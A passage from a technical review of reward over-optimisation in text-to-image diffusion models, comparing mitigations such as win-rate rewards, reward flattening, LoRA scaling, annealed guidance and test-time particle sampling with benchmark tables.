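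ArtifactReward may also create a new incentive to make simpler pictures, because they have fewer places for artifacts. Its question doesn't mention the prompt, so a generator could raise the score by hiding hands or leaving out difficult objects. The content rewards discourage this to some extent, and WISE's consistency grade did not fall noticeably in any of these runs. But studies of other rewards suggest that such shortcuts may appear only with longer training.

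ArtifactReward can no longer serve as a held-out check for defects once a developer trains on it. The natural replacement would be to have people count malformed objects before and after training. The paper's example pictures look cleaner, but its benchmark results all depend on automatic judges.

### Win rates instead of scores

Dividing rewards by a group's standard deviation can turn tiny score differences into strong training signals. *Pref-GRPO*, by Wang and colleagues, describes these "illusory advantages" as a major cause of reward hacking. Its method has a judge compare every pair of pictures in the group and uses each picture's win rate as its reward.

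Using win rates instead of scores limits the influence of extreme scores. Suppose one of nine pictures contains an exploit and scores far above the other eight, whose scores are nearly equal. With ordinary scores, its advantage would be about 2.8. If the judge ranks all nine pictures and puts this one first, its win rate gives it an advantage of only 1.5, regardless of how strong the preference is.

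Win rates don't remove a consistent bias, however. Suppose four pictures are equally good, but the judge always prefers the one with higher contrast. Their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. After normalisation, the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as in the earlier example, where the four scores differed by thousandths. The method helps with near ties only if the judge's choices between them vary enough to cancel out over many groups, so correcting a consistent bias requires a better judge.

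Wang and colleagues used this kind of reward to train FLUX.1-dev with their own judge, UnifiedReward-Flex. For each pair of images, the judge picks a winner on each of three fixed criteria, which are prompt alignment, visual quality and aesthetics, and can add criteria that suit the prompt. It then picks an overall winner. The final advantage gives 70% weight to the three fixed criteria and 30% to the overall result.

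The table compares this with other rewards. UniGenBench and T2I-CompBench test how well pictures follow their prompts.

| Training reward | UniGenBench | T2I-CompBench | CLIP score | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 59.4 | 48.6 | 34.4 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 | 57.8 | 44.8 | 33.4 | 6.23 |
| HPSv3 | 58.0 | 46.5 | 34.1 | 6.37 |
| PickScore | 58.6 | 45.9 | 33.6 | 6.42 |
| UnifiedReward | 60.9 | 49.1 | 34.4 | 6.44 |
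| UnifiedReward-Think | 68.9 | 50.1 | 35.9 | 6.53 |
| UnifiedReward-Flex | 74.0 | 51.4 | 36.3 | 6.56 |

The three preference models raised the aesthetic score but made the pictures follow their prompts less well. UnifiedReward-Flex improved all four measures, even without a KL penalty.

It's hard to tell how much of this comes from win rates, because UnifiedReward-Flex also has a newer backbone, reasons before it chooses, and was trained on reasoning written by GPT-5.2. A cleaner test would train one generator on HPSv3's scores and another on win rates calculated from those scores.

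UniGenBench is also somewhat biased towards this judge, because the training prompts came from the same benchmark and both the judge and the benchmark's evaluator use Qwen3-VL. The gain on T2I-CompBench is only about 3 points, compared with 15 on UniGenBench. But scores on GenEval, which relies on an object detector, also rose, so the improvement isn't limited to measures that resemble the reward.

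Most of the gains were smaller on a stronger generator, FLUX.2-klein-base-9B, than on FLUX.1-dev. GenEval rose from 79.0 to 81.2 and the aesthetic score from 5.89 to 6.06. The T2I-CompBench gain was larger, from 53.7 to 58.6. Unlike the preference models in the Arena tests, the judge didn't make this generator worse on the reported measures.

Win rates make over-optimisation harder to notice during training. Unless some pairs tie, the average win rate in every group is 0.5, so the average reward can't rise as the generator changes. To measure progress, developers have to compare new pictures with ones from the reference model or an earlier checkpoint.

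### Flattening the reward

Direct reward backpropagation can find fine-grained patterns that raise the score without improving the picture. Such a pattern often depends on exact pixel values, so a slight change can make the score drop. Kim and Sim use this to weaken the exploit. Instead of maximising the score of the picture itself, their method maximises the lowest score among pictures very close to it:

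flattened r(x) = lowest r(x + δ), for all changes δ smaller than ρ

Suppose an exploit scores 1.0 but drops to 0.4 after a tiny change, while a good picture scores 0.7 and drops only to 0.65. The flattened reward ranks the good picture above the exploit, reversing the ordinary reward's ranking.

Kim and Sim can't check every possible change, so they take one step in the direction that lowers the score fastest, as in their sharpness measure. They make a similar change to the generator's weights, then calculate the training gradient with both changes in place and apply it to the original weights. The reward model needs no retraining, but each update requires an extra gradient calculation.

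Several generators were trained on HPSv2 with existing gradient methods. The table gives scores on HPSv2's test prompts. HPSv2.1 is a version of the training reward, and PickScore was not used in training.

| Generator and method | HPSv2.1, ordinary → flattened | PickScore, untuned | PickScore, ordinary → flattened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, DRaFT | 26.87 → 28.28 | 20.55 | 20.67 → 20.91 |
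| Stable Diffusion 1.5, AlignProp | 24.93 → 32.02 | 20.55 | 20.21 → 21.53 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, ReFL | 34.95 → 35.81 | 20.55 | 21.96 → 22.13 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, ReFL | 31.21 → 32.66 | 22.56 | 22.66 → 23.08 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, ReFL | 31.22 → 31.43 | 22.40 | 22.37 → 22.41 |

PickScore rose in every row, but so did the training reward. If the method only blocked exploits, we would expect the training reward to fall or grow more slowly. The problem is clearest with AlignProp, where ordinary training had raised HPSv2.1 only from 23.57 to 24.93 and so had hardly optimised the reward. Flattening probably made training more effective, perhaps by steadying the gradients, as well as making exploits less rewarding. Comparing checkpoints with equal HPSv2.1 scores would separate the two effects.

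On Stable Diffusion 3, ordinary ReFL slightly lowered PickScore, and flattening brought it back almost exactly to its starting value. PickScore is also a weak check here because it shares a backbone with HPSv2. ImageReward, which has a different backbone, rose from 1.123 to 1.151 with ordinary ReFL and to 1.168 with flattening.

Kim and Sim also had 17 people compare pictures from the larger generators. The flattened versions won 57% to 65% of comparisons on appearance and 57% to 68% on matching the prompt. They call the study too small for definite conclusions, but its results agree with the automatic scores.

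Kim and Sim set ρ, which controls the size of the change to the picture, to 0.01. If ρ is the length of the whole change, as the formula defines it, each colour value in a 512 × 512 picture changes by about 0.00001, hundreds of times less than the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. Such a small change would remove only extremely sharp peaks in the reward. But Kim and Sim report that changing only the picture helped, as did changing only the weights, so the formula may not fully reflect how their code scales the change.

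Like the sharpness measure, flattening targets only fragile exploits and needs a reward with a gradient. If it blocks the fine-grained patterns, training may rely more on broad features, such as a painted style or a large object on a plain background.

### Larger reward models

A larger reward model might make fewer errors. In Gao and colleagues' language-model experiments, larger reward models allowed more optimisation before quality fell. The evidence for images is less direct.

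HPSv3, which uses a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, was a somewhat safer reward for FLUX.1-dev than the CLIP-based HPSv2. Both made the generator worse at following prompts, but HPSv3 lowered its T2I-CompBench score by 2.1 points instead of 3.7, and its CLIP score by much less. HPSv3 also learned from more comparisons, so its size may not be the reason. UnifiedReward, another vision-language model that scores single pictures, slightly improved prompt-following on the same benchmarks. What a reward model learns to judge seems to matter at least as much as its size.

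Size alone improves accuracy slowly. Wang and colleagues trained UnifiedReward-Flex in four sizes and tested them on MMRB2's human choices:

| Parameters | Agreement with human choices |
|---|---|
| 2 billion | 64.6% |
| 4 billion | 68.5% |
| 8 billion | 69.2% |
| 32 billion | 69.9% |

Increasing the judge's size from 2 to 4 billion parameters gained 3.9 percentage points, but increasing it from 8 to 32 billion gained only 0.7. All the generator training used the 8-billion version, so these results don't show whether a larger judge is harder to exploit.

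*RewardDance* (2025) uses reward models of up to 26 billion parameters. It scores a picture by the probability that the reward model answers "yes" when asked whether the picture is better than a reference picture. The paper reports that pictures' rewards kept varying more during training when the reward model was larger, and takes this as evidence that larger reward models are more resistant to reward hacking.

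If the rewards keep varying, that suggests the generator isn't making nearly the same picture every time, since those pictures would get nearly the same reward. But it doesn't rule out other exploits, because the rewards would also vary widely if half the pictures contained a high-scoring exploit and half didn't. A stronger test would be to have people compare pictures from several checkpoints, with reward models of different sizes trained on the same data.

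### Retraining on the tuned generator's pictures

All these rewards can still give confident scores to pictures unlike any in their training data. A developer can pause training, collect human comparisons of the tuned generator's pictures, add them to the reward model's training data and continue with the updated reward model.

The new comparisons are useful because tuning makes exploits common. In the earlier invented example, one in 1,000 pictures from the reference model was an exploit, so only about 20 of 10,000 pairs would contain one, too few for the reward model to learn much from. After tuning with β = 0.5, about a fifth of the pictures were exploits, and about 3,600 of 10,000 pairs would contain at least one. Raters would consistently reject the exploits, so the updated reward model should learn to score them low.

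A rarer exploit could take its place. Suppose one in a billion of the reference model's pictures has a different flaw that scores 5. At β = 0.5, this flaw is still so rare that the 10,000 pairs would probably contain no example of it. If the developer fixes the score of the common exploit and then weakens the penalty to β = 0.2, the ideal tuned model would show the new flaw in 82% of its pictures. Another round of comparisons could fix that too, provided the developer runs it before weakening the penalty that far.

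Gao and colleagues' formula predicts a benefit from several such rounds, but they didn't test this. The experiments in this section offer little evidence on whether such rounds help image generators. Kim and colleagues, Hong and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues all trained against fixed scorers. Lee and colleagues' reward changes as the generator trains because it uses the generator's current weights, but it uses no new human judgements.

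Training a reward model on broad data does not fully prevent over-optimisation. The Arena preference model was trained on votes covering more than 100 generators, yet quality still declined when FLUX.2-dev was trained with it as the only reward. Votes on other generators' pictures may include few examples of the exploits that this training run produces.

ArtifactReward would be easy to update in this way because its question requires only about 200 labelled pictures. Updating a preference model takes many more comparisons, and the developer has to keep the older ones in the training data to preserve what the model learned from them. The raters also have to notice the problem. If they choose quickly between two attractive pictures and miss an extra finger, the updated reward model won't learn to penalise it.

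## Adjusting the strength of optimisation when images are generated

A developer who trains with a KL penalty has to choose its strength in advance, and trying another strength means training again. Other methods let the strength be chosen when images are generated. Some blend the tuned generator with the original one. Others leave the original weights unchanged and steer each image towards a high reward during generation.

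### Turning down the weight update

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps a generator's original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. If a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, the tuned layer computes

output = W x + s · B A x

where A and B are the trained matrices and s is normally 1. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, W has a million numbers. If A reduces the input to 8 values and B expands them to 1,000 again, A and B together have only 16,000. Because the addition is separate, anyone who has the model can change s after training. Setting s to 0 gives the original model, and values between 0 and 1 give something in between.

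The result isn't an average of the two models' outputs. Suppose tuning doubles the output of each of two successive layers, raising the final output from 1 to 4. At s = 0.5, each layer multiplies its input by 1.5, so the final output is 2.25, not the average of 2.5.

Clark, Vicol and colleagues introduced DRaFT in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) and found that the images change smoothly as s rises. To test whether scaling limits over-optimisation, they trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPSv2 and evaluated it with PickScore. Scaling worked better than early stopping or a KL penalty. It was also more convenient than the penalty, because a single training run covered every value of s, while each penalty strength needed its own run.

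The comparison has two weaknesses. PickScore shares a backbone with HPSv2, and Clark and colleagues computed the KL penalty only at the last denoising step, where it does little to preserve an image's layout.

There is also a theoretical argument for scaling. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, treat the training loss as a bowl with its lowest point at the tuned weights. If a penalty of strength λ pulls the weights back towards the original, with the same curvature as the bowl, the lowest point moves to

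original weights + update / (1 + λ)

Setting s to 0.5 therefore corresponds to λ = 1, and 0.2 to λ = 4. But this holds only if the loss keeps its bowl shape back to the original weights and training has reached its minimum. Neither is likely if training stopped while the reward was still rising.

Clark and colleagues also trained separate updates on PickScore and HPSv2, then scaled each one and added them together. Combining them doesn't slow image generation. The mixed models' images were more saturated and detailed than the original model's, so mixing doesn't remove a bias that both reward models share.

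### Starting with the original model and finishing with the tuned one

LoRA scaling weakens the tuned model equally at every denoising step. Jena and colleagues argue that the early steps, which settle the layout, need more protection than the late ones, which add detail. In their method, annealed importance guidance (AIG), both models make a prediction from the same noisy image, and the sampler uses a weighted average:

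prediction = γ · original + (1 − γ) · tuned

γ = 1 − ((T − t)/T)^p

Here t counts down from T to 0 as the picture emerges, and the user chooses p. A larger p keeps the original model in charge for longer:

| Progress through denoising | Weight of original model, p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Halfway | 50% | 75% | 97% |
| Three quarters | 25% | 44% | 76% |
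| Nine tenths | 10% | 19% | 41% |
| End | 0% | 0% | 0% |

AIG needs no further training, but it roughly doubles the computation for each picture because both networks have to run.

The weighted predictions correspond to a series of distributions proportional to p_ref^γ · p^(1−γ), where p is the tuned model's distribution. When γ reaches 0, this is just p, so a sampler that fully explored every distribution in the series would end up with the tuned model's repetitive pictures. AIG keeps its variety because a nearly finished picture can't change layout in the few steps that remain.

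Using the original model for the early steps also has a drawback. In Clark and colleagues' tests with 50 denoising steps, the tuned weights had to be active for at least the last 10 to 20 steps to change an image substantially, but using them in the early steps helped too.

#### What the inevitability proof assumes

Jena and colleagues motivate AIG with a proof that reward hacking, by which they mean collapse onto very few pictures, is inevitable without regularisation. The proof formalises the earlier point that, without a penalty, a model gets the highest average reward by producing the top-scoring picture every time.

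The proof makes four assumptions:

- Training maximises the average reward and nothing else.
- The generator can represent any distribution of pictures.
- Training reaches the optimum.
- Only one picture, or a few isolated ones, has the top score.

Early stopping breaks the third assumption. Using text accuracy as the reward breaks the fourth, because every correctly spelled sign scores 1, so an optimal generator could still produce varied images. The lettering runs by He and colleagues still lost variety, so collapse can happen where the proof doesn't apply. Jena and colleagues list direct preference optimisation among the methods the proof covers, but it is usually derived from an objective with a KL penalty, which breaks the first assumption.

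The argument does explain a failed experiment by Clark and colleagues, who tried to prevent the collapse by randomly switching off parts of the aesthetic predictor during training. Variety collapsed even when they switched off 95% of it. Averaged over all the random choices, the weakened predictor is still a fixed reward with its own top-scoring picture.

Jena and colleagues conclude that reward hacking doesn't come from deficiencies in the reward. That is true of the loss of variety, but such deficiencies do affect the quality of the images the model still produces.

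#### The trade between reward and variety

To measure the trade-off, Jena and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Stable Diffusion XL with DRaFT to optimise either PickScore or HPSv2. They compared the variety of each tuned model's images with the original's, using 50 images for each of 40 prompts. One of their measures, the spectral distance, compares how widely the images' features spread and ignores a shift of the whole set towards a new style.

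With PickScore as the reward, AIG kept more variety at a given reward than either LoRA scaling or a KL penalty. Its advantage was smaller with HPSv2. LoRA scaling tended to do better than the KL penalty with PickScore but did worse with HPSv2, so Clark and colleagues' preference for scaling may not hold for every reward.

The KL penalty may have done badly partly because its gradient, like the reward's, ran only through the last denoising step. Stable Diffusion XL gave good pictures at a penalty strength of 10, while Stable Diffusion 1.4 did best at 0.1 and broke down at higher values. A stronger penalty should hold a model closer to the original, so the breakdown seems to come from unstable training. Testing each of the eight strengths took 32 GPU-hours, for a total of 256 for each pairing of generator and reward.

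In a user study, 36 people cast more than 1,500 votes on sets of nine pictures. They preferred AIG to unrestrained DRaFT for both variety and quality, and AIG's pictures matched the prompt no less well. The study didn't compare AIG with LoRA scaling or a KL penalty, so the evidence that it beats them comes from automatic metrics.

AIG restores the variety of layouts but leaves much of the tuned style in place. On prompts that asked for photographs, its CLIP scores were slightly lower than those of LoRA scaling, which Jena and colleagues attribute to the tuned model's cartoonish look. AIG also can't do much to correct content. If a prompt asks for three deer and the original model has already laid out four, the tuned model takes effect too late to change the number. Jena and colleagues acknowledge this limit and report little improvement in how well pictures match their prompts.

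### Sampling from the tilted distribution without training

In *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization*, Kim, Kim and Park (2025) leave the generator's weights unchanged and try to sample images directly from the tilted distribution, which is the ideal result of training with a KL penalty. (This is not the Kim team that developed TextNorm.) In their two-dimensional tests, reinforcement learning and reward backpropagation missed some of the clusters in this distribution.

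An older approach, guidance, shifts each denoising step in the direction that raises the expected reward. The difficulty is to value an unfinished picture. The correct value is

V(x_t) = β · ln(average of e^(r(x_0)/β))

over all the finished pictures x_0 that the noisy image x_t could become. If x_t is equally likely to become a picture that scores 0 or one that scores 2, its value at β = 1 is 1.43. Computing this average would mean finishing the picture many times, so guidance methods usually score a single estimate of the finished picture. Early on, that estimate is a blur of the possible outcomes, and its score can be badly wrong.

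Kim, Kim and Park's method, Diffusion Alignment as Sampling (DAS), reduces the effect of these errors by working on several candidates, or *particles*, at once:

1. Start with M samples of pure noise.
2. For each particle, propose a slightly cleaner image, shifted towards a higher predicted reward.
3. Estimate the finished picture from each proposal in one jump, and score it.
4. Calculate how likely the original model was to take the same step.
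5. Combine the two results into a weight, then copy the particles with high weights and drop those with low ones.
6. Repeat until the pictures are finished, gradually raising the influence of the reward.

The weight for one step is

w = [p_ref(x_{t−1} | x_t) / q(x_{t−1} | x_t)] · e^((λ_{t−1} · r̂_{t−1} − λ_t · r̂_t)/β)

where q is the shifted proposal, r̂ is the estimated score and λ rises from 0 to 1. The first factor lowers the weight of a step that the original model would rarely have taken.

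Raising λ gradually, known as tempering, limits the influence of early estimates. Suppose four particles have estimated scores of 5.0, 5.2, 5.4 and 6.0, with β = 0.2. If the reward counted in full, the best particle would get 93% of the weight, and its copies would replace nearly all the others. If the reward counted for a tenth, the best particle would get 33%. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025) describes tempering as a way to reduce the bias from inaccurate estimates at high noise.

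With few particles, the weighted sample only approximates the tilted distribution, but it approaches the exact distribution as the number of particles grows. *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) restates this property.

#### Results and cost

Kim, Kim and Park report that DAS achieved higher aesthetic scores and PickScores on Stable Diffusion 1.5 than the fine-tuned models they compared it with, with no loss of variety or of performance on other rewards. They found the same advantage on Stable Diffusion XL. In a test with limited reward queries, DAS raised both the target reward and unseen rewards by up to 20%, while other methods' unseen rewards fell. The unseen rewards are also automatic scorers, so they may miss the same defects as the target reward.

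Traditional particle methods typically need thousands of particles. Tempering lets DAS use far fewer, but it still has to run the generator and backpropagate the reward's gradient through it for every particle. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, generating an image with 16 particles would take about 48 times as much computation as usual.

Whether DAS takes more GPU time than training depends on how many pictures people want. Suppose an ordinary picture takes 2 seconds of GPU time, so one from DAS takes 96. The 32 GPU-hours that Jena and colleagues used for one training run would then be enough for 1,200 DAS pictures. Beyond roughly that number, training takes less GPU time, unless the developer keeps changing the reward.

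*Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) tries to avoid the recurring computation by training the generator on good pictures found through search. *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* (2026) also criticises existing methods for the amount of computation their gradients or trial completions require. No study seems to have compared test-time sampling with KL-penalised training at equal total computation, so it remains unclear which gives better pictures.

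Other researchers are improving where the particles start. In *Ψ-Sampler*, Yoon, Min and colleagues (2025) argue that particles drawn from ordinary Gaussian noise cover the high-reward regions poorly, so they use the reward to choose the starting noise. *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* (2026) also addresses how the starting particles are chosen. Such methods make the search more powerful, but also better at finding rare exploits.

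Exact sampling can't guarantee alignment without over-optimisation, despite the title of Kim, Kim and Park's paper. In the earlier invented example, exploits made up 96% of the tilted distribution at β = 0.25. That figure assumed no training errors, so a perfect version of DAS would produce the same proportion of exploits. DAS can, however, avoid the extra loss of variety that occurs when training settles on part of the distribution.

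### Optimising the initial noise

A user can also leave the generator unchanged and search for noise that leads to a high score, as Abdel Magid and colleagues did in their tests of race and gender. In *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024) prove that each noise update raises the average reward if the step is small enough and the reward changes smoothly with the noise. The theorem covers only the proxy reward, so it doesn't guarantee better pictures.

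Methods of this kind also require extra computation for every picture. Clark and colleagues ran an earlier one, DOODL, for 20 updates per picture, which made generation about 60 times slower. Jena and colleagues estimated that DOODL, with its default settings, would take about 775 GPU-hours for some 1,600 prompts, or nearly half an hour per prompt. AIG took less than 30 minutes for the whole set. A related method, ReNO, is much faster because it uses generators that make a picture in a single step.

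Tang and colleagues found that optimising the noise without restraint sometimes gives high-scoring pictures outside the range that the original model produces. The generator learned to turn Gaussian noise into pictures, and the optimised noise may no longer look Gaussian. For Stable Diffusion's usual 512 × 512 pictures, Gaussian noise has 16,384 values, and its length (the square root of the sum of their squares) is almost always within 2 or 3 of 128. Noise with a length of 150 would practically never have occurred in training.

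One simple safeguard is to rescale the noise after every update, as DOODL does. ReNO instead penalises noise vectors of unusual length. But noise can have the right length without looking random. If all 16,384 values were exactly 1, the length would be the expected 128, although no random draw would look like that. Tang and colleagues therefore use results from high-dimensional statistics to penalise noise that would be very improbable as a Gaussian sample.

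In *MIRA* (2025), example images made by optimising the noise without a safeguard have high contrast, excessive saturation or an unnatural look. The paper shows that a tiny change in the noise can produce a very different image, so keeping the noise close to its starting point doesn't keep the image close to the original. *MIRA* therefore regularises the distribution of images directly instead of limiting the noise.

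A probability check on the noise can also miss exploits, because the original model produces its rare exploits from ordinary noise. If one picture in a billion contains an exploit, best-of-n would need about a billion samples to find one, but a gradient-based optimiser might find one in a few dozen updates while keeping the noise plausible.

### Choosing a strength with the same scorer

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) shows over-optimisation at generation time in language models. It tested ARGS, a method that factors a reward model's score into the choice of each token. Increasing the reward's influence raised the average reward, but the share of answers that GPT-4 judged at least as good as the comparison fell below 40%. A tight cap on the reward per token prevented this.

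The right strength depends on how good the scorer is, which can't be determined from its scores alone. Khalaf and colleagues developed HedgeTune to find the strength that gives the highest true reward, but it requires some measure of true quality. They also suggest drawing the number of candidates in best-of-n from a Poisson distribution, so that the average can be 1.5, for instance, which gives weaker selection than always using two candidates.

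For a single picture, the user can provide the missing judgement. Clark and colleagues' large-scale model sometimes added elaborate detail when the prompt called for a simple style. A user who notices this can lower s for that prompt and keep it high for others, which a fixed KL penalty doesn't allow.

Some harms, such as the gender shift described earlier, can't be seen in a single image. Someone who asks for a doctor and gets a man therefore has no reason to turn down the optimisation strength. Detecting such a shift takes many images, generated from many prompts at each strength the service offers.
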